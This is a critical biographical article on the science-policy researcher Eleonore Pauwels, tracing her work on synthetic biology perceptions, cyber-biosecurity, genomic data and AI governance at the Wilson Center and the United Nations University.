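# Eleonore Pauwels: a career in the governance of biotechnology and artificial intelligence

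## Training and research on synthetic biology, to 2013

Eleonore Pauwels is a science-policy researcher who studies how governments, companies and citizens deal with new technologies, at first in biology and later in artificial intelligence. She started at the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union, and then worked for about ten years at the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars in Washington. She later held posts at the United Nations University and the Global Center on Cooperative Security, a security-policy institute. The US Congress founded the Wilson Center in 1968 as a memorial to President Wilson. It is a nonpartisan institution with public and private funding, where researchers and officials meet. Pauwels belonged to its Science and Technology Innovation Program (STIP), which aims to connect technologists with policymakers and industry. Most of her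 work there up to 2013 was on synthetic biology.

Synthetic biology is the design and construction of new biological parts and systems, or the redesign of existing ones. It grew out of genetic engineering, in which scientists add, delete or alter stretches of an organism's DNA. According to *Words, images and gender*, an article on public perceptions of the field, genetic engineers generally work with genes and metabolic pathways from nature, while synthetic biologists want to design new systems using engineering principles such as standardisation and modularity. In a typical project, a team writes a DNA sequence on a computer, makes it chemically, inserts it into a bacterium or yeast and checks whether the cell produces the intended fuel, drug or flavouring.

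McLeod and Nerlich (2017), in *Synthetic biology, metaphors and responsibility*, tentatively credit the term "synthetic biology" to the French biophysicist Stéphane Leduc in 1912. The modern discipline dates from about 2005, when scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), including the engineer Drew Endy, adopted the term. They called their standard DNA parts "BioBricks", and engineering vocabulary of this sort became one of Pauwels's main subjects.

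### Education and the European Commission

Pauwels came to the field from politics and law. An early staff page, the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Eleonore Pauwels*, lists a master's degree in European public policy and politics from Sciences Po in Paris and the University of Bath. She then studied European law and regulatory governance, as they apply to EU research policy, at the College of Europe, a postgraduate institute in Bruges. The page gives no dates for her studies and does not name a degree from Bruges.

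It also places her in the Governance and Ethics Unit of the Commission's research directorate in 2006–2007. She was a trainee there for five months, from October 2006 to February 2007, according to the title page of the booklet she wrote during that time. Later biographies omit this detail. For example, the Wilson Center's *Eleonore Pauwels* profile lists only "Formerly European Commission" and the name of the directorate, which a reader could easily take to mean a staff career.

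In the booklet *Ethics for Researchers*, Pauwels (2007) explained to scientists how to get a proposal through ethics review under the Seventh Framework Programme, the EU research funding scheme then starting. Scientific evaluators first judge a proposal's merit and flag any ethical problem. A second panel, with members from law, philosophy, medicine and other fields, then reads the flagged proposals and meets to agree on a view. Proposals involving research interventions on human beings, human embryonic stem cells or non-human primates go to the second panel automatically.

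One of her cases shows how detailed such a review could be. A study of diet and coeliac disease planned to enrol 1,000 infants and 16,000 schoolchildren. Reviewers estimated that 160 of the children would bear more than a minimal burden with no direct benefit, so they found that the design violated the Council of Europe's convention on human rights and biomedicine.

Only one page of the booklet covers dual-use technology, which can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, or both civil and military ones. Its procedural advice is to set up an advisory board and have it review how the project exploits and publishes its results. This coverage is thin, considering how much of her later work deals with the problem.

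In 2007 she became a Public Policy Scholar at the Wilson Center. The center's profile dates the term to 2007–2008 and describes a project on the "progressive 'Ethnicization' of Science and Governance", with cognitive enhancement technology in the EU and the United States as its case. Cognitive enhancement is the use of drugs or devices to improve memory, attention or other mental abilities in healthy people. "Ethnicization" is almost certainly a mistake for "ethicization", the habit of turning political disputes about science into matters for ethics experts. It is unclear what the project produced, since the center's list of her major publications starts in 2011 and includes nothing obviously from it. The early staff page already lists her primary focus as comparing how Europe and the United States govern synthetic biology. Her job title in these years is also unclear, since that page uses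 both "Visiting Scholar" and "research scholar", and her own slides from August 2013 still use "Public Policy Scholar".

### What Americans knew about synthetic biology

In August 2008 the Wilson Center set up a Synthetic Biology Project with money from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation. Public opinion of the field was one of the project's first subjects, and in 2009 Pauwels published a review of the earliest American evidence. Others had collected most of it. The Cultural Cognition Project at Yale Law School had surveyed 1,500 adults online in March 2008, and Peter D. Hart Research Associates, a Washington polling firm, had telephoned 1,003 adults between 20 and 25 August. Hart and the Wilson Center had also held two focus groups in Baltimore on 6 August, one with eleven women and one with nine men. Pauwels analysed the focus-group discussions, which no article had yet reported, and compared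 them with the polls.

Sixty-seven per cent of Hart's respondents had heard nothing about synthetic biology, and only 9 per cent had heard "a lot" or "some". Yet two thirds were willing to weigh its risks against its benefits. In the Yale survey, 56 per cent of those who felt familiar with the field expected the benefits to outweigh the risks, compared with 54 per cent of those who did not. This small difference counts against the common hope that people come to favour a technology as they learn about it.

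Participants in the two Baltimore groups knew little about synthetic biology and seemed to base their opinions on cloning, stem cells and genetic engineering, even after reading a description of the field. Biofuels were the most popular application in both groups. Participants were divided over medical uses because several disliked the idea of having anything engineered inside their bodies. One woman crossed out the word "construct" on her reading sheet because it did not sound natural. Participants in both groups doubted that federal agencies could regulate the field adequately, but they still chose government oversight most often. One man reasoned that voters can at least remove a government. Pauwels warned that a sample of twenty people was too small to support definitive conclusions.

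Hart Research Associates continued to poll for the Synthetic Biology Project, interviewing 804 adults between 10 and 14 January 2013 for *Awareness & Impressions Of Synthetic Biology* (2013). Of these, 23 per cent had heard "a lot" (6 per cent) or "some" (17 per cent) about synthetic biology, while 30 per cent had heard a little and 45 per cent nothing. The combined figure had been 22 per cent in 2009 and 26 per cent in 2010, so awareness rose after 2008 and then changed little. Even 23 per cent may overstate public awareness, because when interviewers asked what synthetic biology was, one in ten mentioned prosthetics or artificial organs and nearly as many mentioned synthetic oils and materials.

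In both 2008 and 2013 the interviewers asked about risks and benefits, read out a short account of the field, and asked again.

| View of synthetic biology (% of adults) | 2008, before | 2008, after | 2013, before | 2013, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits will outweigh risks | 21 | 28 | 18 | 24 |
| About equal | 29 | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| Risks will outweigh benefits | 16 | 35 | 15 | 33 |
| Not sure | 34 | 8 | 27 | 5 |

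Hart concluded that information moves people towards concern, but the results can be read more narrowly. The share of undecided respondents fell by 26 points in 2008 and 22 in 2013, which accounts for nearly all of the gains on both sides. On balance, people without a view acquired one, and about three quarters of the gain went to the risk side. Respondents had also just heard a script that mentioned weapons, environmental harm and moral questions about the definition of life, and a different script might have produced a different split. Despite the increased concern, 61 per cent wanted research to go ahead, while 34 per cent wanted a ban until scientists understood the risks better.

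Pauwels used the poll in *Lost in Translation?* (Pauwels 2013), a talk at the US State Department on 16 August 2013. She said respondents became "more polarized" as they heard about the science, which is fair, since both camps grew. Her figure of 22 per cent for people most concerned about biosafety is harder to match to the poll, because Hart reported 20 per cent for effects on human health and 12 per cent for damage to the environment.

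Pauwels published her second review, *Public Understanding of Synthetic Biology*, in *BioScience* in February 2013. It drew on four years of American research and described public feeling as ambivalent. People were enthusiastic about applications that met social, medical or environmental needs, but uneasy about engineering biology without studying the long-term consequences. Above all, they wanted oversight to be transparent and accountable.

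Hart's January poll, which appeared too late for the review, only partly supports this. As her account would predict, 51 per cent of respondents would have supported releasing modified mosquitoes to control a local disease, and only 33 per cent welcomed food additives made by bacteria. But more were worried (52 per cent) than hopeful (41 per cent) about a fertiliser that helps crops survive drought and prevents soil erosion, despite its obvious environmental use.

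A broader objection to research of this kind is that it can treat the public as a hazard for scientists to manage. The social scientist Claire Marris examines that image of the public in *Construction of Imaginaries of the Public as a Threat to Synthetic Biology*. The objection could be made to at least the last lines of Pauwels's 2009 review, which recommended listening to public concerns so that scientists could keep the public's trust. By the time of her State Department talk, she had changed her position. She listed "Just secure public acceptance?" among the misconceptions to avoid and proposed including citizens in innovation itself. Hart's polls had found low public awareness of synthetic biology, and Akin, Rose and colleagues, in *Mapping the landscape of public attitudes on synthetic biology*, likewise found from several years of national survey data that Americans did not generally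 feel informed about the field.

### Counting newspaper stories

If hardly anyone knew the field first-hand, the press had unusual freedom to define it. Pauwels co-wrote two studies of press coverage for the Synthetic Biology Project. *Trends in American and European Press Coverage of Synthetic Biology* (Pauwels and Ifrim 2008) covered January 2003 to January 2008, and *Trends in Press Coverage of Synthetic Biology* (Pauwels, Lovell and Rouge 2012) covered 2008 to 2011. For the later study, the team searched LexisNexis, a news database, for "synthetic biology" or its equivalent in daily newspapers from the United States and six European countries. After removing duplicates and passing mentions, they had 233 American and 729 European stories. Software sorted paragraphs by keyword, and researchers, including native speakers, read the flagged articles in context.

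Coverage jumped in January 2008, when the institute of the biologist and entrepreneur Craig Venter announced the largest DNA structure yet built, and again in May 2010, when it announced a bacterial cell running on a synthetic genome. That same day, President Obama asked his bioethics commission to examine the field, and the commission's report in December brought another rise.

In earlier American stories, the leading concern was biosecurity, the danger of deliberate misuse. Between 2008 and 2011, biosafety, the danger of accidental harm, overtook it, with 102 stories to 61. In Europe, ethics became the leading concern. "Natural", "artificial" and "machine" were among the most common framing words in the American press, while German papers often used *Gentechnik* (genetic engineering), a word with a long political history in Germany.

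The main claim, that coverage grew from 88 stories to 233 in the United States and from 112 to 729 in Europe, needs qualification. The earlier European sample consisted of six newspapers each for Britain and Germany and two each for five other countries, while the later search covered many more. The American total of 88 included broadcast transcripts; only 65 were newspaper articles. Counts for individual newspapers are more reliable. *Le Monde* went from 8 stories to 24, the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* from 5 to 20 and *The New York Times* from 10 to 23. Coverage did grow, but the sixfold rise in Europe is partly a result of the broader search.

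A second finding has a similar weakness. Pauwels and colleagues concluded that reporting had become more balanced in both the United States and Europe. The American figures support this, as stories that mentioned only benefits fell from 51 per cent to 39 per cent. For Europe, they compared the new figure of 35 per cent with an earlier 51 per cent, but in the 2008 study 51 per cent is the American figure. Only 28 per cent of the earlier European stories had left out the risks. On those numbers, European newspapers were already cautious, and there is no clear sign that they became more so.

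### "Mind the Metaphor"

Pauwels's best-known piece from this period grew out of the same interest in wording, and she tried out its argument in February 2013 at the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. In the abstract of that talk, *Synthetic Biology*, Pauwels (2013) cited an experiment in which Stanford psychologists found that people who read about crime described as a wild beast lean towards more law enforcement. She argued that comparing organisms to computers likewise leads people to think that scientists understand and control the organisms.

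The finished version, "Mind the Metaphor", appeared as a commentary in *Nature* on 29 August 2013. Pauwels had worked on it with Andrea Loettgers, a philosopher of science at the California Institute of Technology. They had examined more than 1,000 articles on synthetic biology, four years of American press coverage, interviews with synthetic biologists, policy reports, congressional hearings and meetings of the bioethics commission.

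In the late 1990s, physicists, engineers and computer scientists entered biology with the idea of programming cells, bringing terms such as switches, oscillators and logic gates. These terms guided real designs, but the comparisons soon proved inadequate. Pauwels gives the example of the gene as a light switch. A lamp comes on whenever current flows, but whether a gene becomes active, and how strongly, depends on many factors at once, such as which proteins are present and what the cell's other genes are doing. Because the effect of each factor is hard to isolate, a genetic circuit can still fail in the cell even when its diagram is broadly correct.

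Pauwels's State Department slides quote a researcher she interviewed at MIT in April 2012. The researcher said the misconception comes from "engineering concepts which are not yet practices", and that in general "our designs actually don't work very well", partly because the designers do not understand the biology well enough.

Pauwels wrote that scientists who talk to each other this way mostly know the limits of the terms, but that problems start when others hear them. At the press conference of May 2010, Venter presented his cell as a self-replicating species "whose parent is a computer". His team had designed a genome on a computer, built it chemically and transplanted it into an existing cell, which supplied everything else needed for life. Later that year Jay Keasling, a leading synthetic biologist at Berkeley, told a congressional committee that his field puts organisms together from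 well-characterised components, much like building a computer from a hard drive, a sound card, a motherboard and a power supply. Legislators who took this literally would believe that reliable, controllable organisms already existed. In Pauwels's view, such talk widens the gap between what scientists can do and what policymakers and the public expect.

Pauwels thought metaphors were essential to doing and explaining science, and she did not want scientists to give them up. She also thought shared engineering language had helped biologists, physicists and engineers become one research community. She proposed bringing experts from several disciplines into the assessment of a new technology, so that someone would notice when a phrase was overstated. Her example was the molecular biologist Bonnie Bassler, who told the bioethics commission that the word "creation" in the title of the Venter team's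 paper misdescribed the findings: "They cloned." Her model was the Wilson Center's meetings, where experts and lay people had discussed an arsenic biosensor and an algal biofuel before either reached the market.

Pauwels's piece is convincing as a description of a mismatch between words and laboratory practice, and other scholars had reached similar conclusions. McLeod and Nerlich set it beside a 2011 warning by the synthetic biologist Víctor de Lorenzo and a 2013 paper by Maarten Boudry and Massimo Pigliucci, who thought engineering analogies might do more harm than good. Manuel Porcar and Juli Peretó later went further than Pauwels and urged the field to drop the machine model altogether.

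The claim that the metaphors mislead the public is weaker. The commentary contains no counts from the thousand articles and no test of what listeners believed after hearing Venter or Keasling, and the Stanford experiment was about crime. McLeod and Nerlich also recall that social scientists similarly feared that describing genes as blueprints would make people genetic determinists, and research by Celeste Condit suggested that this fear might rest on an impression.

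Pauwels's own material gives mixed evidence on whether computer metaphors had persuaded Americans that biologists were in control. If they had, one would expect a calm public, but her focus groups kept asking who would be in charge if something went wrong. On the other hand, 28 per cent of the people who had heard a fair amount about the field in 2013 expected its benefits to outweigh its risks, against roughly one in ten of those who had heard nothing. Enthusiastic coverage may explain the difference, but so could equally education and income, which were associated with both awareness and optimism.

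"Metaphor" may not be the right word for all of the engineering language. Many synthetic biologists mean it literally, because they intend to make cells behave like assemblies of standard parts, and McLeod and Nerlich point out that BioBricks are actual pieces of DNA. On that view, Keasling's motherboard was a prediction stated as present fact. The MIT researcher's "not yet" has the same implication. Pauwels's complaint about the hearing still holds, because Congress was hearing about the present. But part of her case depended on the state of the technology in 2013 and would weaken as designs became more reliable.

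The remedy is sensible but untested. Bassler's correction came after the paper and the press conference had been reported around the world, and Pauwels gave no evidence that the Wilson Center's meetings had changed how anyone spoke. She was consistent, though, in wanting the discussion early. She presented "Too soon to tell?" to the State Department as another misconception, and proposed bringing the disciplines together while research was still under way. The same slides mention a new grant of four million euros for an international project on these questions, later called SYNENERGENE.

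## Citizen genomics and the AI Lab at the Wilson Center, 2013–2018

The four-million-euro grant mentioned in Pauwels's 2013 slides funded SYNENERGENE, a European Union project on "responsible research and innovation" in synthetic biology. This is a policy term for involving citizens, companies and officials in discussions of a technology while scientists are still developing it. Pauwels had proposed something similar in "Mind the Metaphor". The grant supported a consortium that included the Wilson Center, and her profile there describes her as co-principal investigator, one of the researchers who jointly lead a grant. According to SYNENERGENE's short partner page, *Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars*, the center was responsible for the project's international dimensions and contributed to its "Research & Policy" platform. The page does not mention Pauwels, so it does not confirm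 her title.

She also explained the science to the public. SYNENERGENE's *Wilson Center Interview on Human Genome Editing* links to a video of her answering questions about genome editing, which changes an organism's DNA at chosen places using tools such as CRISPR. She gave a TEDxCERN talk on CRISPR and wrote three pieces for *Scientific American* between 2015 and 2017.

Pauwels was writing about genetic data by 2013. She published "Watch Where You Shed Your DNA" in *Slate* that May and "Our Genes, Their Secrets" in *The New York Times* that June. She later cited the *Times* article when writing about companies that keep genetic knowledge as a trade secret.

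### Citizen health innovators

In September 2016 Pauwels and her long-standing collaborator Todd Kuiken, a researcher at North Carolina State University, received a grant from the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, an American health philanthropy, for the Citizen Health Innovators Project. The project focused on people who develop treatments and medical devices outside the usual institutions. Some of them work in community biology laboratories, shared workshops where people can do biology without belonging to a university or company. The Wilson Center's *About the Citizen Health Innovators Project* describes these laboratories as open to all ages and reliant on cheap, widely available equipment.

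*Citizen Health Innovators* (Pauwels and Kuiken 2017) explained why such work had become possible. Amateurs could now obtain machines that copy DNA, portable machines that read it and gene-editing kits, and sequencing a human genome cost about $1,000. Patients could study their own genetic data. Crowdfunding supplied the money, and the parents of two girls with Batten disease, a rare neurodegenerative illness, had raised about $2.6 million to hire their own research team. The other main cases were Tal Golesworthy, an engineer who designed a surgical device for his own heart condition, and Dana Lewis, who built an "artificial pancreas" around an algorithm that calculates her insulin needs. The article does not place any of these cases in a community laboratory, so it is better evidence for patient-led invention than for the laboratories.

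The governance problem they describe is mostly a lack of review. A grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, could take a year and involved peer review. A crowdfunded project could start within 30 days of its launch with no official check on safety or ethics. It was unclear who was liable if the promised results never came, or whether journals and agencies would accept the data. Inventors were reluctant to share designs because they feared regulators.

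Pauwels and Kuiken proposed "adaptive oversight", to be worked out with innovators through regular contact with patients, ethicists and regulators. They hoped this would create a "culture of responsibility" and warned that heavy-handed treatment could drive inventors underground. The project also built an online map of innovators. *Citizen Health Innovators*, the Wilson Center's launch statement, presented the map as a way for inventors to network and as a tool for government regulators. This second use would have given inventors who feared regulators good reason to stay off the map.

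The proposal is sympathetic but lacks detail. Pauwels and Kuiken did not say who would review a risky experiment, who could stop one, or whether people who experiment on themselves should face the same rules as those who distribute devices to others. The project description refers to establishing a "social license to operate" and creating public trust, which fits poorly with Pauwels's warning in 2013 against merely securing public acceptance. Her profile lists a related brief from May 2017, *The New Bio-Citizen*, but no final report or set of rules from the project.

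### Biology as a computer-security problem

Pauwels's clearest early step towards work on security came before the health grant. In March 2016, she and Apratim Vidyarthi, then a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *How Our Unhealthy Cybersecurity Infrastructure Is Hurting Biotechnology* (Pauwels and Vidyarthi, 2016) that US cybersecurity policy neglected the biotechnology industry. President Obama had announced a national cybersecurity plan the month before, with a proposed $19 billion in the 2017 budget. Pauwels and Vidyarthi wanted the plan to cover what Pauwels and others later called cyber-biosecurity, the protection of biological data, laboratories and production from digital attack.

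Biologists now store DNA sequences as computer files, which Pauwels and Vidyarthi argued exposes them to theft. A thief could use a patient's file for insurance fraud or identity theft, and the patient cannot change her genome as she would a password. A company that designs organisms could have its designs stolen. Pauwels and Vidyarthi also warned about "cloud laboratories", where a scientist specifies an experiment on a laptop and robots carry it out elsewhere. An intruder could steal the results or alter the experiment, and they thought someone might use such a service to build a dangerous organism.

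Pauwels and Vidyarthi cited real attacks on ordinary administrative and medical records. Hackers had broken into the health insurer Anthem, whose database covered 78.8 million people, and into the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps the records of US federal employees. Criminals had also held a Los Angeles hospital's data for ransom. Pauwels and Vidyarthi gave no case of a stolen genome or a sabotaged cloud experiment, and their warning that one bad breach could "break the industry" was a forecast. They also worried that clients of Ginkgo Bioworks, which makes custom organisms, could copy an organism's genetic code after delivery, which better encryption at Ginkgo would not prevent.

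They recommended encryption standards for genome sequencing and storage, incentives for companies to invest in security, and better consumer education. They suggested the government could require "gene guard" systems to detect tampering with sequences. Their most distinctive idea was a cyber version of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, where companies would share information about threats and plan a common defence. This is sensible because a company that hides a breach leaves its competitors exposed to the same attack.

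The brief's basic complaint has held up well. In April 2025, nine years after the brief, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created, called on the federal cybersecurity agency to do more to protect the sector (Livesay, 2025, *National security commission sees opportunity to address cyber needs for biotech*). The commission expected that the worst attacks were still to come.

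The wording of the 2016 brief is odd for Pauwels, who three years earlier had criticised scientists for talking about cells as if they were computers. She and Vidyarthi called DNA a "computing language" and "the very program that regulates the functioning of our cells", and wrote of scientists booting up a "blank cell". The analogy is harmless for stolen files, because thieves can copy a file whatever its sequence does in a cell. It is more misleading when the brief turns to working organisms, whose behaviour is much harder to predict.

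### The race with China

AI became a main subject of Pauwels's work in *Who Will Own The Secrets In Our Genes?* (Pauwels and Vidyarthi, 2017). Her profile dates this brief to November 2017, but February is almost certainly right, because its cover is dated February and its notes list web pages consulted on 27 January.

The brief is about precision medicine, which fits treatment to a patient's genes and circumstances. Machine-learning systems look for patterns across genomes, medical records and daily habits, which requires very large datasets. Pauwels and Vidyarthi reasoned that the country whose companies collected the most data could develop the best diagnostic tests, patent them and keep the underlying knowledge secret. Their main example was iCarbonX, founded in Shenzhen in 2015. It had raised more than $600 million and wanted to sequence 100 million genomes. In January 2017 it announced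 a $100 million investment in PatientsLikeMe, a Massachusetts network whose members share information about chronic diseases.

These investments were documented, as was the 2013 purchase of the Californian company Complete Genomics by BGI, a Chinese sequencing firm. The comparison of government spending is less reliable. Pauwels and Vidyarthi wrote that China's $9 billion programme "eclipses" the $215 million Obama had requested for precision medicine, but the Chinese figure covered fifteen years and the American one a single budget. Spread evenly, China's programme came to $600 million a year, a little under three times the American figure rather than more than forty times.

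They acknowledged that AI turning the data into better medicine was still a forecast. They noted that a system might link a mutation to a disease without being able to identify what the mutation did, and that its accuracy might vary between populations. The evidence of security risks had grown since 2016, with ransomware attacks on several American hospitals and a breach at Quest Diagnostics that exposed the data of 34,000 patients. They presented the Quest breach as proof that hackers had moved on to genomic sequencing companies, but did not say that the stolen data included any genetic sequences.

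They opposed self-regulation and asked Congress to commission a study of cybersecurity in genomics and to reconsider the laws on health privacy and genetic discrimination. They also told the incoming Trump administration that there should be no "Cold War on technology" and proposed talks with China on shared norms for genetic data. The word "race" in the brief's title is in some tension with this advice but doesn't contradict it.

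Their emphasis on economics fits later analysis better than their references to a nation's "security arsenal". According to Stanford Law School's *Geopolitics and Strategic Competition Behind U.S.-China Genomic Data Policies*, American concern about the transfer of genomic data is mainly economic, and experts regard genetic weapons as a distant prospect at best.

### Connected laboratories

Pauwels turned to biological weapons more directly that September. In *The Intelligent and Connected Bio-Labs of the Future* (Dunlap and Pauwels, 2017), she and Garrett Dunlap, a doctoral student in biology at Harvard, described converging technologies, which gain new uses and new risks when combined. Companies could already make DNA to order, and robots in cloud laboratories could perform more than 40 kinds of task. Each service reduces the manual skill needed to make a dangerous organism. Dunlap and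 Pauwels feared that someone with bad intentions could combine several of them and do little laboratory work in person.

They thought the existing controls dated from an earlier period. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, binds states, but the new tools were also available to small groups. Its review conferences had discussed new technologies but produced no new guidance. An industry consortium responsible for over 80 per cent of the world's DNA synthesis voluntarily checked orders and customers against official lists, but the screening had gaps.

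Dunlap and Pauwels's strongest evidence was that a researcher had re-created the horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, from purchased DNA. This proved that experts could rebuild a virus without a stored sample, but not that beginners could. Dunlap and Pauwels acknowledged that the work required experimentally capable people. They wrote that the number of such people was growing "at a staggering rate" but gave no figure.

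In 2017, AI's contribution to the danger was largely a forecast. Machine learning was helping scientists read DNA and predict what genes do, but a pathogen engineered to evade vaccines was something that might appear "soon". Dunlap and Pauwels also saw AI as a defence, because software might recognise signs of engineering in an unknown sample. Only a few laboratories were working on this, with little money, and Dunlap and Pauwels considered investment in AI and sequencing possibly the best protection available. Pauwels returned to the combined risks of AI and biotechnology in her UN report and her later papers on cyber-biosecurity.

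A month later, in *How to Optimize Human Biology*, Johnson and Pauwels (2017) considered AI and genome editing together in medicine. They asked whether doctors might come to "optimise" healthy people and what would follow from viewing human biology as a machine. Pauwels was again suspicious of that comparison, at least in this paper.

### The AI Lab and the privacy report

In August 2017, *The Great US-China Biotechnology and Artificial Intelligence Race* (Kuo, 2017) still introduced Pauwels as Director of Biology Collectives, the title she held during the health project. Her profile lists a video about "The AI Lab" from that November, so the lab probably began, or at least took its name, that autumn. Her Foreign Policy Research Institute biography gives the full name as the Anticipatory Intelligence Lab. "Anticipatory intelligence" is close to foresight, the organised study of possible futures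 to inform present decisions, and the lab did policy research within STIP. The abbreviation was presumably deliberate, but a reader who sees only "Director of the AI Lab", as in her 2018 SynBioBeta conference biography, could easily think she led a team building AI systems.

As director, Pauwels called AI "a set of technologies too powerful for humankind to refuse" in a Wilson Center interview, *The Dual Nature of Artificial Intelligence*, and warned about its effects on privacy, work and inequality. The most substantial publication from her time as director is a March 2018 report in *Artificial Intelligence and Privacy in the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (Denton, Pauwels and colleagues, 2018). Sarah Denton was a research assistant at the Wilson Center and George Mason University.

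The report opens with an imagined morning in which a voice assistant reads a man's health data from an implant, street cameras record his movements, and a city-wide system called City Brain rates everyone's behaviour. Days later he receives a court summons for attending a meeting of amateur biologists, the group Pauwels was trying to bring into contact with regulators. Denton and colleagues call the scenario "still hypothetical". The danger they describe is that a company or government combines minor records from many separate devices, and software then infers things the person never disclosed. The companies that profit from the data also guard them, which creates a conflict of interest.

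Much of the evidence for the separate parts was solid:

- A London hospital trust had given Google's DeepMind data on about 1.6 million patients, and the British regulator ruled in July 2017 that the trust had broken data protection law.
- A leak had exposed the personal details of more than 200,000 Malaysian organ donors.
- By one estimate, the FBI's face recognition database covered half of all Americans.

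No real city had yet combined such records the way the imagined one does, and the report sometimes blurs the difference. City Brain was the name of a real Alibaba system, intended for traffic, emergency dispatch and crime prevention. Denton and colleagues also write that India had ordered a national DNA database as part of Aadhaar, its identity scheme, although a few pages earlier they correctly describe the DNA measure as a draft bill. They write that European law lets companies process personal data only with consent, but the EU's data protection regulation accepts other grounds, such as a contract or a legal duty.

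Denton and colleagues recommended public education, privacy talks with China and more cooperation between government, industry and ethicists. Their main proposal was for "non-stigmatization tools", which would stop AI systems from using personal data to discriminate, but they asked what such tools would look like and whether they could be built. They considered blockchain, a shared digital ledger that is hard to alter, and doubted that it would be enough. They were candid about these uncertainties, but left legislators with a research question and little to enact. In *Searching for Privacy in the Internet of Bodies*, published in the spring 2018 *Wilson Quarterly*, Pauwels and Denton imagined a 2075 in which young people no longer know what personal privacy means.

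Pauwels left the lab within about a year. *elly pauwels*, a biography for the Bio Summit, a gathering of community biologists, places her at the United Nations University and lists the directorship as a past role. It also calls her "a former official" of the European Commission, although she was a trainee there for five months. It is unclear whether anyone succeeded her or when the lab closed. STIP later ran "Technology Labs", which the Wilson Center describes as six-week seminar series, but they have no obvious connection with her lab.

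### The Wilson Center after 2025

On 14 March 2025 President Trump ordered the Wilson Center to shrink to the minimum its founding law requires. Staff from the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, arrived at the start of April. Bravender (2025) reports in *Inside Trump's takedown of a prominent DC think tank* that the center's president stepped down and fellows received termination notices. High North News reported that about 130 employees went on leave and five people remained. In an email of 7 April, the Wilson Center (2025) told supporters that it had stopped its planned programmes and would keep only a few fellowships.

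*Think tank brings back fellows after Trump cuts* (Bravender, 2025) reported that the Wilson Center remained open with a smaller staff and a narrower focus, and that two former diplomats returned as distinguished fellows that September. In May 2026 the center announced eleven new research fellows, chosen from more than 600 applicants (Wilson Center, 2026). Most of their projects concern foreign policy and regional security, and none is on biotechnology. Pauwels's profile lists her as a "former Global Fellow" without giving dates, so it is unclear whether that affiliation ended before the cuts or with them.

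## Research fellow at the United Nations University, 2018–2019

Pauwels joined the Centre for Policy Research of the United Nations University (UNU-CPR) in New York in 2018, after directing the AI Lab in Washington. The university is the UN's research and teaching body, and *About UNU-CPR* describes the centre as a think tank for issues of interest to the UN and its member states. The centre took its current form in July 2018, when the university merged its New York office with policy experts previously based in Tokyo, according to *UNU-CPR Strategy 2019-2021*. It can advise UN officials, but its recommendations do not commit the UN to any policy.

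Pauwels was Research Fellow on Emerging Cybertechnologies by June 2018, when the International Peace Institute (2018), a New York think tank, listed her as a speaker at a symposium on AI. A later biography at the Social Science Research Council dates the fellowship to 2018 and 2019 without giving months. She seems to have remained affiliated with the Wilson Center for part of that time, since a December seminar notice from the United Nations (2018) lists both affiliations.

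The post covered AI in general and especially its combination with other technologies. In an interview with Ashraf (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Work of the UN*, Pauwels described AI in itself as "just a form of enhanced computation" and thought its convergence with other fields was the interesting part. Her example was biometric data, measurements of the body such as fingerprints or faces. AI can search a large biometric database, but the database is hard to secure and attractive to identity thieves. AI can also automate the thieves' hacking or help to detect it. She cautioned that many of the positive uses were still ideas or at a very early stage.

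Her other early concern was how few people design these systems. Pauwels (2018), in *The Ethical Anatomy of Artificial Intelligence*, put the number at about 0.004 per cent of the world's population, or roughly 300,000 people. She cited facial recognition that fails on darker skin as an example of what such a narrow group can miss, and contrasted "tech-leaders" with "tech-takers", the countries and communities that use what others design. In the same post she wrote that she had spent five years thinking about the governance of "AI and emerging technologies". She had worked on emerging technologies for longer than that, but AI became a main subject of her publications only in 2017.

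### The AI and Global Governance platform

In October 2018 UNU-CPR launched "AI and Global Governance", an online platform where researchers, officials and company leaders could publish short essays. Cockayne and Pauwels (2018) opened the platform with *AI & Global Governance*, in which they asked whether the multilateral system, through which states make rules together in bodies such as the UN, would survive AI. The United Nations University's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Governance* lists three themes: AI's effect on relations between states, the governance of AI itself, and possible futures.

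Both pages list Pauwels as the platform's leader. Her employer published them, but they date from the time or close to it, and she co-wrote the launch post, so there is little reason to doubt that she led it. Neither page describes her duties, but the centre curated the essays, so her work probably included finding contributors and choosing what to publish.

Both pages also trace the platform to a mandate in the Secretary-General's strategy on new technologies, but that claim needs more qualification. The *UN Secretary-General's Strategy on New Technologies* (2018) is an internal plan for how the UN should learn about and use technology. On its last page, António Guterres promises that his office and several UN departments will work with the university on a "digital participatory platform". Outsiders would use it to advise the UN on how to engage better with them and with new technologies,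 and his office would adjust the strategy periodically.

An essay series on AI is one way to collect outside views, but the strategy did not ask for a series on AI or on global governance. The evidence supports little beyond the centre's own phrase, "spurred on by a mandate". It is unclear whether any essay changed the strategy, and there is no evidence that Pauwels helped to write it.

### Surveillance, forgery and "cyber-colonization"

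Pauwels set out her main argument in two articles that share much of their wording. The World Economic Forum published *The new geopolitics of artificial intelligence* in October 2018, and the *UN Chronicle*, the UN's magazine, published *How Can Multilateralism Survive the Era of Artificial Intelligence?* on 21 December.

The December article gives more space to benefits. Pauwels expected AI to be crucial to the UN's prevention agenda, its effort to avert conflicts and crises. Her best example was the Famine Action Mechanism, which the World Bank was building with the UN and other partners. Software from Microsoft, Google and Amazon would detect when a food shortage was about to become a famine, and the mechanism would direct money to the sources of the shortage.

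Her main worry was what she called "precision surveillance", in which cameras, sensors and databases record a person's face, genes and behaviour, and software combines the records to infer emotions and predict conduct. Some of this was already happening in 2018. A talking doll, My Friend Cayla, sent recordings of children to remote servers, which led to a complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission and a ban in Germany. In China, according to a newspaper report she cited, 5,000 school students had given photographs and saliva samples without informed consent for a database of faces and genomes.

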